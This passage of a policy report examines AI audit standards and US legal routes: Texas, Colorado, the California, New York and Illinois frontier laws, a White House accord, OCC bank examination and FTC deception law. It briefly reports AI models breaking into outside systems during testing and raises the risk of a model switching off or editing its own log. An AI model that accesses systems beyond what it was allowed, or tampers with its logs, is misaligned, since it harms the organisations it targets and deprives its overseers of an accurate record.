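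The summaries are risky because, if the company runs the system that writes them, the auditors are again reading what the client has prepared, as they did at PIP. The auditors should at least be able to pick some summaries at random and read the originals. The public would see only a shortened or redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Customers would have to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence, which makes the check on auditors more important.

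The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem. Many of the people who understand how to train the most capable models work for the companies that need auditing, and waiting periods would further delay some of them from becoming auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditing firms pool their experts, that accreditation come in tiers, and that software do more of the routine work. They want the number of auditors to grow quickly without lowering quality, but those aims conflict. ISO and IEC have already had to relax the rules for audit team leaders in ISO/IEC 42006 until the end of 2027.

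Rechecks would make existing auditors more honest, as they seem to have done in Gujarat, but they can't give auditors skills they lack. If neither the first auditor nor the second knows how to detect that a developer has swapped in a different model for the test, both will report in good faith that everything is in order.

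## How United States law uses the standards

Most American companies do not have to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, because no general federal law requires it. Officials who want better records have used other means. Texas offers a defence in court to some companies that follow NIST's guidance. California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. The White House has obtained promises from six companies, and federal examiners review how banks use AI. Any company that advertises compliance with a standard must do so truthfully.

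| Route | Who can act | On what evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour (Texas) | State attorney general | Documents demanded after a complaint; the company has to show that it qualifies for the defence | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues |
| Mandate (California, New York, Illinois) | State attorney general | Published safety plans and incident reports; in Illinois also an auditor's report from 2028 | Up to $1 million; in New York and Illinois up to $3 million for later violations |
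| Voluntary commitment (White House accord) | Nobody, under the accord itself | Audit results that the company may keep private | None |
| Supervision (national banks) | Federal bank examiners | Any of the bank's records | Orders and fines |
| Deception law | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general under similar state laws | The claim, compared with the company's records | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |

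### The Texas defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans a few intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Evidence that a system treats one group worse than another does not by itself prove intent.

Only the attorney general can sue. A complaint through the attorney general's website can lead to a formal demand for information. Most of what the attorney general can demand is general descriptions of the system's purpose, data, outputs and safeguards, but the demand can also cover any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation, which could include event logs. The attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice before suing. If the company fixes the violation in that time, supplies documents that show how, and changes its policies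 to prevent a repeat, there is no lawsuit.

A company can use its compliance with NIST's guidance as a defence only if it discovered the violation through an internal review. It must substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. A company that discovers a violation through testing or a complaint has a defence without following any framework, so the incentive to adopt the Profile is rather weak.

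The Act does not expressly require the company to discover the violation before the attorney general does, or to stop it afterwards. A court may well read such a condition into the Act, since otherwise a company could find a violation, continue it and still escape liability.

The words "most recent version" make clear which edition applies, but they give companies no time to adapt to a new one. A company that had followed the old Profile for two years could apparently lose its defence the day NIST published a new one. Ohio's 2018 data security law, which gives a similar defence to companies that follow NIST or ISO security standards, allows them a year to comply with a revision.

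### Proving substantial compliance

In other areas of law, courts usually accept substantial compliance if someone has met the essential requirements and missed only details. NIST's Profile, however, suggests more than 200 actions for each organisation to choose from and requires none of them.

Suppose an employee of the furniture retailer edits the chatbot's system prompt so that it refuses refunds to customers who mention a disability. The Texas attorney general receives a complaint, and the retailer responds that its own quarterly review had already found the instruction. For this defense to succeed, the retailer must also show that it was substantially complying with the Profile.

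If the retailer had carried out 120 of 200 actions, it could claim 60%, but the figure would mean little because some of the actions, such as those on faked images or dangerous chemistry, have nothing to do with refunds. The attorney general could answer that the retailer let anyone edit the system prompt without approval, and that this gap matters more than the 120 actions. The retailer would reply that NIST only suggests controls on changes.

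A court could more sensibly examine how the retailer made its choices. The retailer would need a document from before the complaint that lists the actions it considered relevant, gives a reason for leaving out the others, and names someone who approved the list. Such a document is close to a Statement of Applicability under ISO/IEC 42001, and it turns a set of suggestions into commitments that a judge can compare with evidence. The retailer would also need records showing that staff did what the list required, and reliable dates to prove that the review took place before the complaint.

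An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might be the easiest evidence to present. The legislature built the defence around a NIST document, but ISO/IEC 42001 probably counts as "another" framework because it is internationally recognised and covers risk management. An outside auditor has also checked the company against the standard's requirements. The attorney general could still object that the certificate's scope leaves out the chatbot, or that the auditors sampled other records.

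### Colorado's change of mind

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave standards a larger role. It required companies that used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care. They could demonstrate this care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to the law firm Goodwin in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). LawFuel, a legal news site, describes the programmes as aligned with either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

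The Colorado Act never took effect, because the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the Act's start date of 30 June. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the yearly impact assessments and the affirmative defences. A company in Colorado therefore gains no special defence by following NIST or ISO standards.

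The replacement law may still do more for traceability. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) reports that companies using AI for important decisions must make certain disclosures, explain decisions, correct errors, let people request a human review and keep records for three years. The old exemptions for federally regulated companies are gone. If the plumber from the worked audit lived in Colorado and applied to a bank there, the bank would have to explain its refusal. It could hardly do that without the input and the model's result, and a certificate for its management system would not help.

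Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The plumber could not sue under it, but he could still use ordinary anti-discrimination laws.

### Three state laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 instead address catastrophic risk. They cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so they don't apply to a hospital that loses track of its X-ray model's version. Most of their duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single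 incident.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't specify a particular ISO or NIST document, and a developer that mentions ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework doesn't have to be certified to it. New York's Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

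California law forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own published frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can compare it with what the company did.

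Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. Large developers must have one every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step from disclosure to independent verification.

The Illinois audit rules set several terms that certification leaves to a contract. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit includes an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Apart from the fee, auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the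 fee may not depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even though the fee doesn't depend on the result.

The audit criteria are less clear. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, the first of those terms refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, and frontier AI safety has no set of rules with the same standing. An auditor could borrow from ISO 19011, the accounting profession's rules for other kinds of assurance work, or the assurance levels that Brundage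 and colleagues propose. These help an auditor plan the work and judge evidence, but none sets a limit on how much help a model may give to someone building a weapon.

Law firms also describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, while DLA Piper (2026) describes one limited to the section on frontier AI frameworks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", the same flexible test as in Texas.

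Much will depend on what each developer puts in its own framework. Suppose one company promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both release a model after an afternoon of tests by their own staff, an auditor can report a breach at the first company but would struggle to do so at the second. Another phrase that Crowell & Moring quote from the Act, "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", might help the auditor if most competitors do more testing. Still, a careful developer has a reason to promise less, just as the bank in the worked audit had a reason to delete its control on keeping inputs.

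The auditor must report on the developer's compliance or lack of it and make recommendations, according to DLA Piper. The Act also requires the report to be published, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Customers will therefore learn more from the report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, whose audit findings are confidential.

Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois or New York laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law does not bar private suits as explicitly, although only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. Whistleblowers in California can sue over retaliation. A first penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a developer just above the threshold, so the published report may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

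Illinois also accepts compliance with "equivalent" federal standards, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*. The promises that the White House obtained in September 2026 are unlikely to qualify, because they are too general to compare with the state's requirements.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

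Under deadlines set in December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the 31st of that month. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring commitment by signing a contract on 30 December, before the auditor has examined any logs.

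Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length the accord's description of the four layers, which names no ISO or NIST standard. The auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. The minimum standards due in January are also internal. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so common criteria may follow.

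Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments or what independence means, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Another technology auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both are right about the gap, though they have a commercial interest in audits, and Schellman issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The companies could fill part of the gap at little expense by adopting ISO/IEC 42006's rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

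For the technical criteria, SP 800-53 would be a better source. One of the accord's aims is that models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026, and some of the targeted organisations never noticed. In such a case, the developer's own log may be the only record. An auditor should check whether a model under test can switch off or edit that log, the kind of tampering that control AU-9 is meant to prevent.

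PYMNTS also reports that the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. If an auditor found that a developer's monitoring had failed for a month, the board committee would be responsible for making sure the company fixed it, but the public might never hear about it. The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later turn its measures into law.

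### What bank examiners can ask for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations. In November 2026 it gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI (called "SI" in the document). The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents. Separate OCC guidance covers older kinds of models, such as the statistical credit model in the worked audit, so the new framework would matter more if the bank replaced that model with a language model.

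It has sixteen components under six "pillars", and some components fall under more than one. The last column lists examples of questions an examiner might ask a bank whose AI agent handles loan applications.

| Pillar | Components | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent refuse a loan, or only recommend a refusal? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | How many applicants could one faulty instruction affect? |
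| Control | Human control, model risk, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Who can edit the agent's instructions? |
| Oversight | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting | Who looks at the refusals that staff have reversed? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Does logging continue when a standby server takes over? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendors, internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank reconstruct a refusal from last spring? |

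The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with less weight given to how sophisticated the technology is. In one of its examples, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. An examiner should therefore not excuse a bank from keeping good logs just because its software is old or simple.

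Documentation and auditability belong to the last pillar, which is meant to provide evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". In the worked audit, the June test report and approval could not show that logging still worked in September. An examiner who wanted evidence of continued operation would need something like the auditor's comparison of letters with log entries, repeated regularly.

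Internal audit shares a component with "independent challenge". In bank supervision, challenge usually means that qualified people outside the development team can question a model and get it changed. That is more demanding than NIST's outcome on independent review. An examiner could ask for a case in which the reviewers objected and a record of what the developers then changed. If the reviewers have approved forty agents without objecting once, the examiner has reason to read some of those approvals closely.

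The framework mostly lists things that examiners "may" consider and banks "could" do, and it doesn't require banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk. On paper it is no stricter than NIST's framework, but bank examiners have much more power than NIST. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a person reviewed and approved it.

A certifier has only the access its client agrees to, and the client can always go without the certificate. An OCC examiner's access comes from federal law, which allows a thorough examination of all of a national bank's affairs and lets examiners question its officers under oath. The bank can't exclude the loan agent from the examination. Federal law also lets banking agencies examine services that outside companies perform for a bank, so examiners may be able to get the log even if a vendor holds it.

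Banks also have less reason to withhold documents from examiners than from certifiers. A bank that gives an examiner a lawyer's memo about a faulty model keeps its legal privilege against everyone else, but giving the memo to a certifier could let an opponent in a later lawsuit demand it. Examination findings are generally confidential, which encourages candour but means customers learn as little from them as from certification audits.

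If an examiner finds weak records, the OCC can tell the bank's directors to correct them. For violations of law or unsafe practices, it can also issue a formal order, which it normally publishes, or impose a fine that grows with each day the violation lasts. Departing from the new framework would not itself be a violation, so an examiner has to connect the weakness to a law or to a danger for the bank.

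United States lending law generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. An American bank would therefore have had to keep the input that was missing in the worked audit, regardless of its Statement of Applicability.

### False claims of compliance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If the furniture retailer advertises in March that it follows NIST's framework, a risk assessment from May can't serve as the basis for that claim.

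The FTC has used a NIST standard in this way. In 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions agreed to pay $250,000 over its advertising claim that its software for dental practices had industry-standard encryption. According to the FTC, the software protected patients' data with a weaker method than the encryption standard NIST recommends. The case relied on the company's own advertising, so it didn't require a law making the NIST standard compulsory.

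Certifiers can be liable as well. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show they met privacy standards, and it told consumers it rechecked the sites every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times, and the company paid $200,000 to settle in 2014. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier that advertised yearly surveillance audits and didn't carry them out could face a similar case.

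A true statement can still mislead. If the X-ray vendor ran an advertisement in the United States that showed its booking software's certificate beside a picture of the X-ray product, the FTC would consider the whole advertisement, not just its literal wording. The scope statement on the certificate would be the FTC's best evidence.

The FTC would probably succeed against a vaguer claim, such as "aligned with the NIST framework", only if the company had done almost nothing, for example if it had no list of its AI systems, no risk assessment and no tests.

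The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, although companies sometimes agree to pay, as Henry Schein and TRUSTe did. The FTC can order the company to stop, and a company that breaks such an order can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. The FTC has no authority over banks, but the OCC can enforce the same ban on deception against national banks.

Deception law could also apply to claims that developers make about the White House accord, even though the accord has no penalties. If a developer announced in January that an independent auditor had confirmed its controls, but the auditor had helped to design them or had not yet tested anything, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. A developer that openly said it had missed the deadline would face much less legal risk.
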